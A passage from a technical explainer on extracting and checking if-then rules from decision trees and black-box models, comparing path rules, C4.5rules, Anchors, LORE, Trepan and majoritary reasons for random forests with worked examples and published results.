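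The strict guarantee can make a rule longer, since some of its conditions may exclude only inputs that never occur. For a tree, the added length is usually small, and the extra conditions still protect the reader if an input that seemed impossible turns up. Someone who wants to contest a decision needs that protection more than a slightly shorter rule. Allowing exceptions is easier to justify for a forest whose strict reasons are too long to read, or for a rough overview of what a model does.

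With a tree, we often don't need to choose, because the search that computes the share also finds the paths that lead to other classes. If there are only a few, the rule can list them as exceptions, as in "if length is short, predict reads, except for follow-ups from unknown authors." This version holds for every completion, and the reader can see exactly where the simpler rule fails.

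## How do path rules differ from rules pruned or searched for on data?

Removing a condition from a path rule makes the rule apply to more emails. The methods described so far accept or reject the removal by checking what the tree predicts for the added emails. An older approach instead counts how often the shorter rule classifies training examples correctly. Quinlan (1987), in *Generating Production Rules from Decision Trees*, turned each path of a tree into an if-then rule, used the training set to generalize the rules one by one, and then refined the collection as a whole. C4.5rules, which Quinlan later released with the tree learner C4.5, follows the same plan.

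### Dropping conditions by estimated error

Suppose a rule matches N training examples and is wrong about E of them. The plain error rate, E/N, would be 0% for a rule that was right about its only example. C4.5rules therefore uses a pessimistic estimate, the error rate at which a rule would have only a 25% chance of making E mistakes or fewer in N cases. For a rule with no mistakes, this works out as

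estimated error = 1 − 0.25^(1/N).

The program tries removing each condition in turn, makes the removal that gives the lowest estimate, and repeats this until every further removal would raise the estimate. For the email tree's rule about short follow-ups from known authors, the figures are:

| Conditions of the rule for "reads" | Matching training examples | Mistakes | Estimated error |
|---|---|---|---|
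| Short, follow-up, known author | 2 | 0 | 50% |
| Short, known author | 6 | 0 | 21% |
| Short, follow-up | 4 | 2 | 76% |
| Follow-up, known author | 5 | 3 | 81% |
| Short | 11 | 2 | 33% |

The path rule has a high estimated error because it covers only two examples. Removing the thread condition adds four examples and no mistakes, so pruning drops that condition. Pruning keeps the author condition because removing it as well would raise the estimated error from 21% to 33%. The resulting rule, "if length is short and author is known, predict reads", is the same one that logical reduction gives. Pruning the other three path rules on these examples also gives the same results as logical reduction.

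The agreement depends on the data. Suppose the tree stays the same, but the training examples also include thirteen short follow-ups from known authors, all of which the person read. The rule "if length is short and thread is new, predict reads" still matches seven examples without a mistake, for an estimated error rate of 18%. Without the thread condition, the rule matches 24 examples and is wrong about two, for an estimated error rate of 16%. C4.5rules would therefore drop the condition, although the tree still predicts "skips" for short follow-ups from unknown authors. Logical pruning would keep it however many examples were added, because the tree has not changed.

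### Why pruned rules need an order and a default

The larger data set would leave the program with these four rules:

- If length is short, predict reads.
- If length is short and author is known, predict reads.
- If length is long, predict skips.
- If thread is follow-up and author is unknown, predict skips.

A short follow-up email from an unknown author matches the first rule and the last, which predict different classes. C4.5rules settles such conflicts by grouping the rules by class and putting first the class whose rules produce the fewest false alarms on the training examples. The "skips" rules produce none, so they come first, and the email is classified as "skips", as in the tree. But the rule "if length is short, predict reads" now applies only to emails that match no "skips" rule, so it doesn't hold by itself, just as a line of a nested if-then-else doesn't.

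The program also discards whole rules that contribute too little to describing the training examples. Only three examples support the rule about follow-ups from unknown authors. If the program discarded that rule, the remaining list would predict "reads" for short follow-ups from unknown authors, while the tree would still predict "skips".

Discarding rules can also leave some inputs without a matching rule. With the original eighteen examples, the pruned rule for short emails keeps either the thread condition or the author condition, so a short follow-up from an unknown author would match no rule if the rule about such follow-ups were discarded. C4.5rules gives unmatched inputs a *default class*, the most common class among the training examples that no rule covers. Here, no rule covers two emails, both of which the person skipped, so the default is "skips".

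Quinlan wanted a better classifier. He reported that the final rules were usually simpler than the tree and more accurate on new cases, and that the method could also combine several trees for the same task. A pruned rule that differs from the tree may well be right about a person the tree gets wrong. If so, that is a good reason to replace the tree, but the rule can't explain the tree's prediction.

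### Logical reduction makes rules overlap without conflict

Removing only the redundant conditions from the email tree gives four rules that together cover ten emails, counting repeats, although only eight emails are possible:

| Reduced rule | Possible emails (of 8) |
|---|---|
| If length is long, predict skips | 4 |
| If length is short and thread is new, predict reads | 2 |
| If length is short and author is known, predict reads | 2 |
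| If thread is follow-up and author is unknown, predict skips | 2 |

A short email in a new thread from a known author matches both "reads" rules, and a long follow-up from an unknown author matches both "skips" rules. No email matches rules for different classes, because the tree assigns each email only one class, and any rule the email matches has that class. Every email matches at least one rule, because it still satisfies the reduced version of its own path rule. The four rules therefore reproduce the tree exactly, in any order and without a default.

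Such an unordered collection is called a *decision set*. According to *Computing Optimal Decision Sets with SAT* (2020), its main attraction is that a reader can understand each rule independently. Decision sets learned directly from data often lose this advantage, because some learning methods prevent conflicts only on the training data and others need a default rule for inputs that match no other rule.

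Huang and Marques-Silva avoid both problems by starting from a tree. For each path, their algorithm finds one sufficient reason among the conditions and writes it as a rule, then deletes duplicate rules. They intend the resulting decision set for settings where running explanation software for every prediction would take too much time or power. Users can read an irreducible explanation directly from the rule that applies.

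The thirteen paths of the meningitis tree discussed earlier become twelve rules because two paths reduce to the same single condition, that the patient has petechiae. The rules contain 44 conditions in total. The paths contain 70 as listed in the paper, although its text gives 75.

Huang and Marques-Silva also converted trees for 44 public data sets. They limited the trees to a depth of nine and required a test accuracy of at least 70%. On average, the conversion reduced 74 paths with 566 conditions to 66 rules with 423 conditions, but the size of the reduction varied widely.

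| Data set | Paths | Conditions on the paths | Rules | Conditions in the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corral | 14 | 56 | 6 | 12 |
| Adult | 76 | 639 | 43 | 212 |
| Spambase | 71 | 509 | 68 | 379 |
| Connect-4 | 345 | 3,021 | 259 | 1,915 |
| Mfeat-pixel | 93 | 658 | 93 | 637 |

The slowest conversion, for Connect-4, took 1.55 seconds. The rules overlap, so they generally can't be converted back into a tree. The method also requires rules without exceptions. If it accepted "short" as a rule for "reads" because it holds for three quarters of the completions, that rule would conflict with "follow-up and unknown author", just as in Quinlan's approach. For rules with exceptions, Huang and Marques-Silva suggest keeping the tree and attaching an explanation to each leaf, so that the tree still determines which one applies.

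Rules can also come from more complex models. *From Formal Boosted Tree Explanations to Interpretable Rule Sets* (Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2023) builds decision sets from exact explanations of boosted trees, which are models that add up the scores of many small trees. These decision sets were more accurate than those learned by leading algorithms, and their explanations were similar in size.

### Anchors: searching for a rule by sampling

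All these methods start from a model whose structure can be inspected. *Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) introduced a method that needs only the model's predictions. It changes parts of an input, observes whether the prediction changes, and searches for a short rule, called an *anchor*, under which the prediction almost always stays the same. In one example, a sentiment model almost always predicts "positive" when a review contains both "not" and "bad".

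The method needs a *perturbation distribution* D, which determines how to vary the input. For text, their version replaces the words outside the rule with similar words of the same part of speech. For tables, it draws rows from a validation data set and fixes the features in the rule at values that satisfy it. If x is the instance and A is a rule that x satisfies, the precision of A is

prec(A) = the probability that κ(z) = κ(x), for z drawn from D with A's conditions fixed.

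Coverage is the probability that an input drawn from D, with nothing fixed, satisfies A. The search then aims to

maximize cov(A), subject to P(prec(A) ≥ τ) ≥ 1 − δ.

The threshold τ is the precision the user requires, 95% in the paper. Here, δ is the accepted chance that the estimate is misleading, set to 5%. It is unrelated to the δ in δ-sufficient reasons, which is a share of completions.

The search builds rules upward from no conditions, the opposite direction from the deletion algorithm:

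1. Form candidate rules by adding each of the instance's conditions to the rules kept so far. In the first round, every candidate has one condition.
2. Draw perturbed inputs for the candidates, run the model on them, and record how often the prediction stays the same.
3. Spend further samples where the ranking is uncertain. The algorithm compares a leading candidate with the rival that could still turn out to be best, and stops when the possible difference is small enough.
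4. Keep the best few candidates, ten in the paper. Keeping several is called a *beam search*, and it prevents one poor early choice from spoiling the result.
5. Accept a kept rule as an anchor if the lower confidence bound on its precision is above τ. If the bounds lie on both sides of τ, draw more samples until the answer is clear.
6. Remember the accepted rule with the greatest coverage. Extend the kept rules by another condition, but drop any extension that could not beat this coverage. Stop when no candidates remain.

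The coverage requirement was new. The forerunner, *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), searched for the shortest rule that was precise enough. Shorter rules usually cover more inputs, but two rules of the same length can cover different numbers of inputs.

### An anchor for the email tree

Suppose D draws from the eighteen training examples, and the instance is a short follow-up from a known author. With so few examples, we can calculate the probabilities that Anchors would have to estimate.

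| Candidate rule for "reads" | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Follow-up | 33% | 44% |
| Known author | 61% | 67% |
| Short | 83% | 61% |
| Short, follow-up | 67% | 22% |
| Follow-up, known author | 61% | 28% |
| Short, known author | 100% | 33% |

No single condition reaches 95%, and "short and known author" is the only pair that does, so it is both the anchor and the sufficient reason. With τ set to 80%, "short" would also be an anchor, and the algorithm would choose it because it covers 61% of the data. That anchor would conflict with "follow-up and unknown author, predict skips", which is the anchor for a short follow-up from an unknown author.

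Coverage can also be the basis for choosing between two sufficient reasons. For a short email in a new thread from a known author, "short and new" covers seven training examples and "short and known author" covers six, so Anchors would rank "short and new" higher. A different inbox could reverse the ranking even if the tree stayed the same.

This sampling can lead Anchors to test the model on combinations that never occur, even though every row it starts with is real. For example, three of the training emails are long, start a new thread and come from known authors. When the rule fixes author at "unknown", these rows become long emails that start new threads and come from unknown authors, and the training data contain no such emails.

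The rule "short and known author" has a precision of 100%, but in a real application the algorithm could only estimate that precision from samples. If the prediction stays the same in 59 samples in a row, a binomial calculation gives 95% confidence that the rule's precision is at least 95%, though there may still be exceptions. More samples raise this lower bound, but it reaches 100% only if someone checks every possible input. A path rule has a precision of exactly 100% over all its completions, and the proof requires no samples.

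### How precise are anchors for decision trees?

Trees are well suited to checking Anchors because the exact precision of any partial assignment is easy to compute for a tree. In *Provably Precise, Succinct and Efficient Explanations for Decision Trees*, Izza, Ignatiev and colleagues (2022) ran Anchors on trees for the seven data sets compared in the previous section, requiring a precision of 95%.

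They ran Anchors once with the original training data and once with uniformly sampled data. The table shows the uniform run, which is the fairer comparison because exact precision weights every combination of feature values equally. For comparison, the last column repeats the length of strict explanations, which allow no exceptions.

| Data set | Conditions in the anchor | Exact precision | Seconds per anchor | Conditions in a strict explanation |
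|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 10.0 | 93.7% | 2.2 | 6.9 |
| Dermatology | 13.1 | 87.2% | 25.1 | 4.4 |
| Chess endgames | 3.6 | 97.3% | 1.8 | 4.9 |
| Letter | 13.7 | 66.3% | 10.2 | 8.2 |
| Soybean | 19.2 | 75.0% | 39.0 | 6.5 |
| Spambase | 28.0 | 65.3% | 834.7 | 7.5 |
| Texture | 17.5 | 31.6% | 402.1 | 6.2 |

Only the chess anchors reached an average precision of 95%, and only they were shorter than the strict explanations. Each strict explanation took about 0.01 seconds or less to compute. With the original training data, the anchors' average precision ranged from 32% to 77%, but that run sampled from one distribution and measured precision under another.

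The same excuse doesn't apply to the uniform run. Izza and colleagues note that the Anchors software can generate samples outside the distribution it receives, which may explain part of the shortfall. Many of the conditions, including 84% of those for Texture, were also on features that the tree didn't test for the instance. Such a condition isn't necessarily a mistake, since a sufficient reason can also use features off the path. But fixing many irrelevant features while leaving relevant ones free would produce this combination of long rules and low precision.

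Anyone who has the tree can therefore get a better rule faster by reading and reducing its path.

### Checking anchors by exact reasoning

Checking an anchor takes more work for other models. In *On Validating, Repairing and Refining Heuristic ML Explanations*, Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva (2019) translated boosted trees into logical constraints, then used a solver to search for an input that satisfies an anchor's conditions but gets a different class.

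Their introductory example is a model that classifies animals using seven trees, each with one test. For a pit viper, Anchors returned "no hair, no milk, not toothed and no fins, predict reptile". A toad in the same data set satisfies all four conditions, but the model classifies it as an amphibian. The model also never tests for hair or teeth, which appear in two of the conditions. An exact explanation has six conditions: no feathers, no milk, a backbone, no fins, no legs and a tail. The toad doesn't satisfy all six conditions because it has legs and no tail.

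In the main experiment, they trained models with 50 trees per class, each of depth three, and explained every distinct instance in five data sets. They called an anchor *optimistic* if the solver found a counterexample, *pessimistic* if it was sufficient but had a redundant condition, and *realistic* if it was sufficient and had no redundant condition.

| Data set | Optimistic | Pessimistic | Realistic | Conditions in an anchor | Conditions in a sufficient reason |
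|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 80.5% | 1.6% | 17.9% | 2.8 | 4.2 |
| Lending | 3.0% | 0.0% | 97.0% | 1.3 | 1.4 |
| Recidivism | 99.4% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 3.3 | 6.0 |
| COMPAS | 84.4% | 1.7% | 13.9% | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| German credit | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 2.2 | 9.0 |

Anchors' explanations rarely included too much, but on four data sets they usually left out something needed for a guarantee. LIME, an earlier method by Ribeiro and colleagues that assigns weights to features, produced fewer of these optimistic explanations there, although the experiment gave it a target length taken from an exact explanation.

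The solver can also repair an optimistic anchor. It starts from all the instance's conditions and tries to remove those outside the anchor first, to keep as much of the anchor as possible. If the anchor for our short follow-up from a known author were just "short", the solver would first find the exception, a short follow-up from a stranger. It would then drop the thread condition, keep the author condition, and finally keep the length condition, which gives "short and known author". Repairs took between 0.12 and 0.41 seconds on average for four of the data sets and 8.26 seconds for German credit.

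However, a single counterexample makes an anchor optimistic, whether the rule fails for half of the inputs it covers or for one in a million. The percentages in the table therefore measure how often anchors hold for every input they cover, and give little information about how precise they are.

### Counting the exceptions

In 2019, Narodytska, Shrotri and colleagues measured precision by estimating how many inputs satisfy an anchor and what share of those keep the predicted class (*Assessing Heuristic Machine Learning Explanations with Model Counting*). They used binarized neural networks, whose weights and activations take only two values, because logical formulas can represent these networks exactly. Counting the solutions of such large formulas exactly is impractical, so they used a program that approximates the count, with a typical error of about 4% in earlier tests.

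They generated anchors for 300 randomly chosen test inputs from each of three data sets. The anchors' reported precision averaged about 99% on each data set. The next table shows the average gap, in percentage points, between the reported precision and the counted precision.

| Data set | All possible inputs | Inputs near the instance |
|---|---|---|
| Adult | 34 | 20 |
| Recidivism | 25 | 21 |
| Lending | 13 | 8 |

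On Adult, the classifier predicted the instance's class for roughly two thirds of all the inputs covered by an anchor with a reported precision of 99%. The gap was smaller but remained for "near" inputs, which satisfy the anchor and differ from the instance in at most half of the remaining features. The problem is therefore only partly that people apply local rules too far from the original instance.

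A comparison on simpler models was more favorable to Anchors. *Explaining Naive Bayes and Other Linear Classifiers with Polynomial Time and Delay* (2020) listed all the sufficient reasons for each prediction, found the features that occur in them most often, and checked how many of those features Anchors had picked. The overlap was generally good on Adult and Spambase. However, more than 2,000 instances had anchors with none of the most common features.

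### What did Anchors promise?

Ribeiro and colleagues define an anchor as a rule for which changes to the other features "do not matter", but they add in the next sentence that the prediction is "(almost) always the same", and their formula explicitly allows exceptions. *Disproving XAI Myths with Formal Methods* (2023) quotes the "do not matter" definition to defend testing anchors as guarantees. Taken literally, that definition would make every anchor a sufficient partial assignment. A counterexample therefore refutes the everyday reading of an anchor, but not the method's formal claim. Ribeiro and colleagues also warn that two anchors with different predictions may apply to the same input, and suggest alerting the user and raising the threshold if this happens.

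The looser reading remains common. *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI* (2025) describes an anchor as a set of conditions that "guarantees the same prediction", but its formula allows that the prediction may differ with probability ε. It also turns anchors into importance scores, which partly measure how unusual a value is, because a feature scores higher if fewer examples in the data satisfy the anchor's condition on it. For the email tree, length would score 0.61 in the anchor "long" and 0.39 in "short and known author" because long emails are rarer in the training examples than short ones.

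The choice of distribution also affects measured precision. In their main test, Narodytska and colleagues counted every combination of feature values as possible, whereas Anchors sampled rows of real data. The Adult data set has separate features for sex and family relationship, so a uniform count includes women recorded as husbands. When Ribeiro and colleagues tested anchors on held-out data, average precision ranged from 93.4% to 99.7% across three data sets and three types of model. Seven of the nine averages were above the required 95%, and the other two were close to it.

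These results are compatible with the low counts, because a rule can hold for nearly all the people in a data set and fail for a third of the possible inputs. A reported precision of 99% therefore means little unless the reader knows which inputs it was measured on. Anchors is less reliable if the model is later given inputs unlike the validation data, or if someone looks for an exception to a rule.

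The strongest case for Anchors is that exact methods often can't be used. The exact checks needed a logical description of the whole model, and the published ones covered boosted trees and small neural networks. Someone outside the company that runs a model may only be able to submit inputs and see the answers. Ribeiro and colleagues applied Anchors to a translation system, an image classifier and a program that answers questions about pictures.

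Anchors has practical limits too. Ribeiro and colleagues show a prediction on the Adult dataset to which the model gave a probability of only 57%. Almost any change to the person's data would have reversed it, so the anchor needed nine of the twelve features and applied to hardly anyone else. The Alan Turing Institute notes that Anchors has to divide numerical features into ranges, which can create arbitrary thresholds, and that checking precision takes many samples when there are many features. *MAnchors* (2025) keeps the same definition of an anchor but speeds up the search by storing rules and adapting them to new inputs.

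The table below compares the four kinds of rule. The column for sufficient reasons applies when the model is a single tree and the program looks for any irreducible reason, not the smallest one.

| | Path rule | Sufficient reason | C4.5rules | Anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The tree | The tree | The tree and its training examples | The model's answers and a way to perturb inputs |
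| Guarantee | Every completion gets the tree's class | Every completion gets the tree's class, and no condition is redundant | None about the tree; an estimate of how often the rule is wrong about the data | Precision of at least τ on perturbed inputs, with confidence 1 − δ |
| Cost | None beyond classifying the instance | Usually milliseconds per explanation | Repeated counts over the training examples, once for the whole set of rules | Many calls to the model per explanation, often taking seconds or minutes |
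| Dependence on data | None once the tree exists | None once the tree exists | Training examples determine the conditions, the order and the default class | The perturbation distribution determines precision and coverage |
| Conflicts between classes | Impossible | Impossible | Possible; the order of the rules decides | Possible; the user has to investigate |

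## What does a path rule prove when the tree is not the whole classifier?

Anchors explains a model by sampling its predictions, without looking inside it. Another way to explain such a *black box* is to train a decision tree on its predictions and read a rule from one of the tree's paths. The tree is a *surrogate*, and its *fidelity* is the share of inputs that it classifies the same way as the black box. A path still proves that the surrogate gives every completion the class in the path's leaf, but the black box may classify some of those completions differently.

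A tree in a random forest raises a similar problem, because the forest's prediction depends on the votes of all its trees.

### Trepan: one tree for a whole neural network

Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, introduced Trepan, an early method that describes an entire neural network with one tree. An ordinary learning algorithm has fewer and fewer training examples to work with as it moves down a tree. Trepan avoids this shortage because the network can classify any input, including invented ones. It works as follows:

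1. Replace the classes of the training examples with the network's predictions.
2. Pick the node with the highest value of reach × (1 − fidelity), where reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the node.
3. Invent inputs that satisfy all the conditions on the path to that node, until at least 1,000 examples are available there. Choose the test that best separates the network's classes.
4. Turn a node into a leaf once sampling gives 95% confidence that the network puts at least 95% of the node's inputs in one class. Stop altogether when the tree has 15 tests.

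The formula in step 2 favors nodes that receive many inputs. A node that receives 30% of inputs with a fidelity of 90% scores 0.03, and one that receives 5% with a fidelity of 60% scores 0.02. Trepan would expand the first node, although the second agrees with the network much less often. If the tree then reaches its size limit, the second node remains a leaf.

Trepan can also use *m-of-n* tests, which an input passes if at least m of n listed conditions hold. The email classifier then needs only two tests, first whether the email is short and then whether at least one of "new thread" and "known author" holds. The rule "if length is short and the thread is new or the author is known, predict reads" covers every email classified as "reads". The rule isn't a partial assignment, because it fixes neither thread nor author.

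Craven and Shavlik compared Trepan with C4.5, which learned directly from the data. They measured accuracy and fidelity on examples held back from training.

| Data set | Network's accuracy | C4.5's accuracy | Trepan's accuracy | Trepan's fidelity | Tests in Trepan's tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 11.8 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 9.2 |
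| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 10.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 11.2 |

Trepan's trees were more accurate than C4.5's on all four data sets, though the difference for promoters was not statistically significant. They were also smaller than C4.5's, which needed 155 tests for protein-coding DNA. However, fidelity is the only measure of how well Trepan's trees explain the network, and an overall fidelity figure gives little information about any one rule.

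### High fidelity can hide an unreliable rule

Suppose the email tree is a surrogate for a neural network, and we compare their predictions for 1,000 emails. The numbers below are invented.

| Surrogate's path rule | Emails covered | Network agrees | Fidelity within the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| If length is long, predict skips | 600 | 594 | 99% |
| If length is short and thread is new, predict reads | 300 | 297 | 99% |
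| If length is short, thread is follow-up and author is unknown, predict skips | 60 | 57 | 95% |
| If length is short, thread is follow-up and author is known, predict reads | 40 | 12 | 30% |
| All emails | 1,000 | 960 | 96% |

The surrogate has a fidelity of 96%, but the network predicts "skips" for 28 of the 40 short follow-ups from known authors. Although the last rule always matches the surrogate's prediction, it is wrong about the network's prediction for 70% of these follow-ups.

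Overall fidelity is an average of the fidelity within each rule, weighted by how many inputs the rule covers. If the overall fidelity is F and a rule covers a share s of the inputs, then in the worst case all the disagreements fall under that rule, so

fidelity within the rule ≥ 1 − (1 − F)/s.

For the "long" rule, this gives at least 1 − 0.04/0.6, or about 93%. For a rule that covers at most 4% of the emails, the lower bound is zero. Trepan's tree for promoters had about ten leaves, so an average leaf covered about 10% of the inputs. The tree disagreed with the network on 14.3% of the test examples, so an average leaf could be wrong about every input it covers.

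Reducing the surrogate's rule can make this harder to see. "If length is short and author is known, predict reads" is a sufficient reason for the surrogate's prediction. Suppose 160 of the 300 short emails in new threads come from known authors, and the network predicts "reads" for all of them. The reduced rule then matches the network's prediction on 172 of the 200 emails it covers, or 86%, but still matches on only 30% of the follow-ups among them.

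### LORE: a small tree around one instance

A single tree may be too simple to imitate a complicated model everywhere, but it may do well among inputs similar to the one we want to explain. LORE, short for "local rule-based explanations", uses this idea. Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018), in *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, generate similar inputs, called *neighbors*, with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly varies a population of candidates and keeps the best. For an instance x, the procedure is:

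1. Start with a population made up of copies of x. In each of ten rounds, swap feature values between some members and replace others with random values that follow the features' distribution in the data.
2. Favor members that are close to x and get the same class from the black box. If κ is the black box and d is a distance between 0 and 1, the score of a member z is [κ(z) = κ(x)] + (1 − d(x, z)) − [z = x], where a bracket counts as 1 if its statement is true and 0 otherwise. The last term discourages exact copies.
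3. Evolve another population from copies of x, this time favoring close members that get the other class.
4. Combine the two populations, usually 1,000 neighbors in total, and train a small decision tree to predict the black box's class.
5. Report the path that x follows as the *factual rule*.
6. Among the tree's paths to the other class, report those with the fewest conditions that x fails. These are the *counterfactual rules*.

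In an example from Guidotti and colleagues, a bank's model denies a loan to a 22-year-old clerk with an income of 800. The factual rule is "if age is at most 25, job is clerk and income is at most 900, predict deny". The local tree has four paths to "grant".

| Path to "grant" | Conditions the applicant fails |
|---|---|
| Age at most 25, clerk, income above 900 | income |
| Age from 18 to 25, other job | job |
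| Age over 25, income at most 1,500, other job | age, job |
| Age over 25, income above 1,500 | age, income |

LORE reports the first two paths. It compares paths in the same way that produces contrastive explanations for a single tree, but it keeps only the shortest results and also gives the values that would be enough. To turn a rule into a concrete suggestion, it changes the input just enough to meet each failed condition, here by raising the income to just above 900.

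The suggestion is certain to change the surrogate's prediction, but the bank uses the black box. In the experiments, the black box agreed with the surrogate's new prediction for only 59% of these counterfactual instances. The instances lie at the surrogate's thresholds, where a small error in imitating the black box is most likely to make the two models disagree.

### How faithful are LORE's rules?

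The experiments covered three data sets about people (Adult, COMPAS and German credit) and three kinds of black box (random forests, neural networks and support vector machines). The next table compares LORE with simpler ways of choosing neighbors. Both fidelity columns use the F1 score, which combines two kinds of error and equals 1 when the models always agree.

| Source of neighbors | Surrogate gives x the black box's class | Fidelity over all neighbors | Fidelity within the factual rule | Black box confirms the counterfactual |
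|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genetic algorithm (LORE) | 96.2% | 0.993 | 0.959 | 58.8% |
| 100 nearest test instances | 92.4% | 0.855 | 0.894 | 34.9% |
| Nearest instances plus random ones | 94.6% | 0.904 | 0.920 | 49.4% |
| The same, with the rarer class repeated | 96.8% | 0.965 | 0.953 | 49.1% |

LORE's fidelity was lower within its factual rule than over all neighbors. These averages also come from the neighbors used to train the surrogate, so fidelity on new neighbors would probably be lower. The genetic algorithm's advantage is clearest in the counterfactual column. For the factual rule, repeating examples of the rarer class worked almost as well.

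In about 4% of cases, the surrogate assigned x itself a different class than the black box did, so its rule explains a prediction the black box never made. This error is easy to catch by comparing the two predictions for x.

Local trees still worked better than one tree for all instances. On German credit, LORE's fidelity within the rule was 0.92, compared with 0.82 for a global tree. On COMPAS, the figures were 0.94 and 0.86, and the local trees were less than half as deep as the global tree.

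In another example, a black box rates a COMPAS defendant as high risk. The surrogate's rule has the conditions that the person is at most 39, African-American and a repeat offender. Unlike a sufficient reason for the black box itself, this rule doesn't prove that race matters to the black box, because the surrogate may use race in place of a correlated feature. Changing only the recorded race and running the black box again would test this directly.

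### Why the rule can change from one run to the next

LORE generates its neighbors at random, so running it twice on the same instance can produce different trees and rules. Guidotti and colleagues ran it ten times per instance and measured the similarity of two rules by dividing the number of features they share by the number that occur in either. Two rules with five features each, four of them shared, would score 4/6, or 0.67. For neural networks and support vector machines, LORE's averages ranged from 0.69 to 0.87, and Anchors' from 0.32 to 0.79.

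Two surrogates that imitate the black box perfectly can still test features in a different order and give different rules, as the two equivalent email trees did. A changed rule therefore doesn't necessarily mean that either surrogate was wrong, and higher fidelity can't remove this kind of instability.

LORE's developers tried to reduce its instability in *Stable and Actionable Explanations of Black-box Models* (2022) by generating five neighborhoods, training a tree on each and merging the trees into one. They measured instability as the largest difference between the features used in five runs on the same instance, where 0 means no difference.

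| Method | Instability between runs | Conditions in the rule | Share of neighbors covered | Precision on neighbors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LORE | 0.259 | 4.9 | 49% | 99.3% |
| Stable version, merged tree | 0.107 | 4.0 | 74% | 77.2% |
| Stable version, retrained tree | 0.107 | 5.1 | 49% | 99.8% |
| Anchors | 0.651 | 5.0 | 28% | 91.2% |

The merged trees give shorter, broader rules with much lower precision. This low precision is hard to reconcile with the trees' reported fidelity of 99.2%. A rule that covers 74% of the neighbors and is wrong for 23% of those is wrong for 17% of all neighbors, yet the whole tree reportedly disagrees with the black box on less than 1% of them. This calculation is approximate because the figures are averages over many rules, but averaging probably can't explain such a large gap.

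The retrained version uses the five small trees to label the neighbors and then trains a new tree on them. It is equally stable between runs, and the black box assigns the stated class to nearly all the neighbors its rule covers. It looks like the better choice for someone who wants a rule that is true of the black box. Both versions are slow, taking roughly five minutes per explanation.

The stable version also accepts constraints on what a person can change. For a 20-year-old whom a neural network rated high risk, the unconstrained counterfactual rules included being older or having a different sex or race. With those features fixed, the remaining suggestions were fewer prior arrests or a longer time between screening and arrest.

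More recent methods keep the local tree but search it differently. *ReasonX* lets a user fix some features and then looks for the contrastive example closest to the instance. In its experiments, even shallow local trees had high fidelity. *Explanations Go Linear* (2025) looks for counterfactual rules among those that similar training instances satisfy, and returns those instances as examples. A real loan applicant whom the model accepted may be more convincing than an invented one whose income is barely above a threshold.

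### When the tree is one vote among many

A *random forest* contains many trees, each trained on a random selection of the data and features, and predicts the class with the most votes. We can read every tree exactly, so this case involves no imitation, but a path in one tree guarantees only that tree's vote.

Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations*, illustrate this with three trees that identify *Cattleya* orchids from the four features used earlier: fragrant flowers, one or two leaves, large flowers and sympodial growth. The trees vote "Cattleya" in these cases:

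- Tree 1: the plant is sympodial, and it either has more than two leaves or has flowers that are both large and fragrant.
- Tree 2: the plant has one or two leaves, or it is both fragrant and sympodial.
- Tree 3: if the flowers are large, the plant has one or two leaves and is sympodial. If they are not, it is fragrant, and it either has more than two leaves or is sympodial.

Any plant with one or two leaves gets Tree 2's vote after a single test. But if the plant has none of the other three properties, Trees 1 and 3 vote against it, and the forest rejects it.

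Joining the paths from all the trees with "and" does guarantee the forest's class, because any input that satisfies all the conditions follows the same path in every tree. The paths from the trees that voted for the winning class are enough, and Audemard and colleagues call their combination the *direct reason*. For a plant with all four properties, the direct reason contains all four conditions. A smaller set of these paths is also enough if it comes from a majority of the forest's trees. For example, the paths from trees 2 and 3 contain only the conditions "one or two leaves, large flowers and sympodial".

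Joined paths can be very long in a realistic forest. One forest in the study has 85 trees with up to eight tests per path, so the joined rule could have as many as 680 conditions before merging.

### Why the joined rule is hard to reduce

For a single tree, we can check a shorter rule by looking for a reachable leaf of another class. Doing this separately for each tree in a forest can give the wrong answer. For example, under the rule "fragrant and sympodial", Tree 2 always votes "Cattleya". Tree 1 votes against it only for plants with one or two leaves and small flowers, and Tree 3 only for plants with more than two leaves and large flowers. No plant can fit both descriptions, so at least two trees always vote "Cattleya", and the rule is sufficient.

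A reliable check has to determine whether any one completion could turn a majority of trees against the class. Audemard and colleagues show that this is coNP-complete. The reason is that a forest can represent any logical formula made of requirements joined by "and", where each requirement is a list of alternatives:

1. Build one tree for each of the p requirements, which votes 1 if the requirement is met.
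2. Add p − 1 trees that always vote 0.
3. A majority of the 2p − 1 trees is p, so the forest predicts 1 only if all p requirements are met.

A rule with no conditions therefore guarantees class 0 exactly when the formula can never be true. Deciding that is the well-known unsatisfiability problem.

Finding an irreducible reason requires checking that the rule has no exceptions and that removing any one condition creates an exception. This problem is complete for the class DP, which combines problems of these two kinds. Finding a smallest reason is harder still. The deletion algorithm still works, but each check now requires a solver, although the number of checks grows only in proportion to the number of conditions, according to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026).

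### What majoritary reasons trade away

Audemard and colleagues propose the *majoritary reason*, which is easier to compute than a sufficient reason. It is a set of the instance's conditions that guarantees the votes of a majority of the trees, and dropping any condition would lose that guarantee. The same majority of trees must agree on every completion, whereas a sufficient reason allows the majority to consist of different trees for different completions.

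This makes the check easy, because each tree can be searched separately. The deletion algorithm then takes time proportional to at most the number of features times the total size of the trees. The cost is that some redundant conditions may remain. The orchid with all four properties has three majoritary reasons:

- fragrant, one or two leaves, sympodial
- fragrant, large flowers, sympodial
- one or two leaves, large flowers, sympodial

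The first two contain a redundant condition, since "fragrant and sympodial" is sufficient. That shorter rule isn't a majoritary reason, because only Tree 2 supports it for every completion, so it is a counterexample to the paper's introductory claim that every sufficient reason is majoritary. With three or more trees, an instance's majoritary reasons can all be arbitrarily longer than its sufficient reasons.

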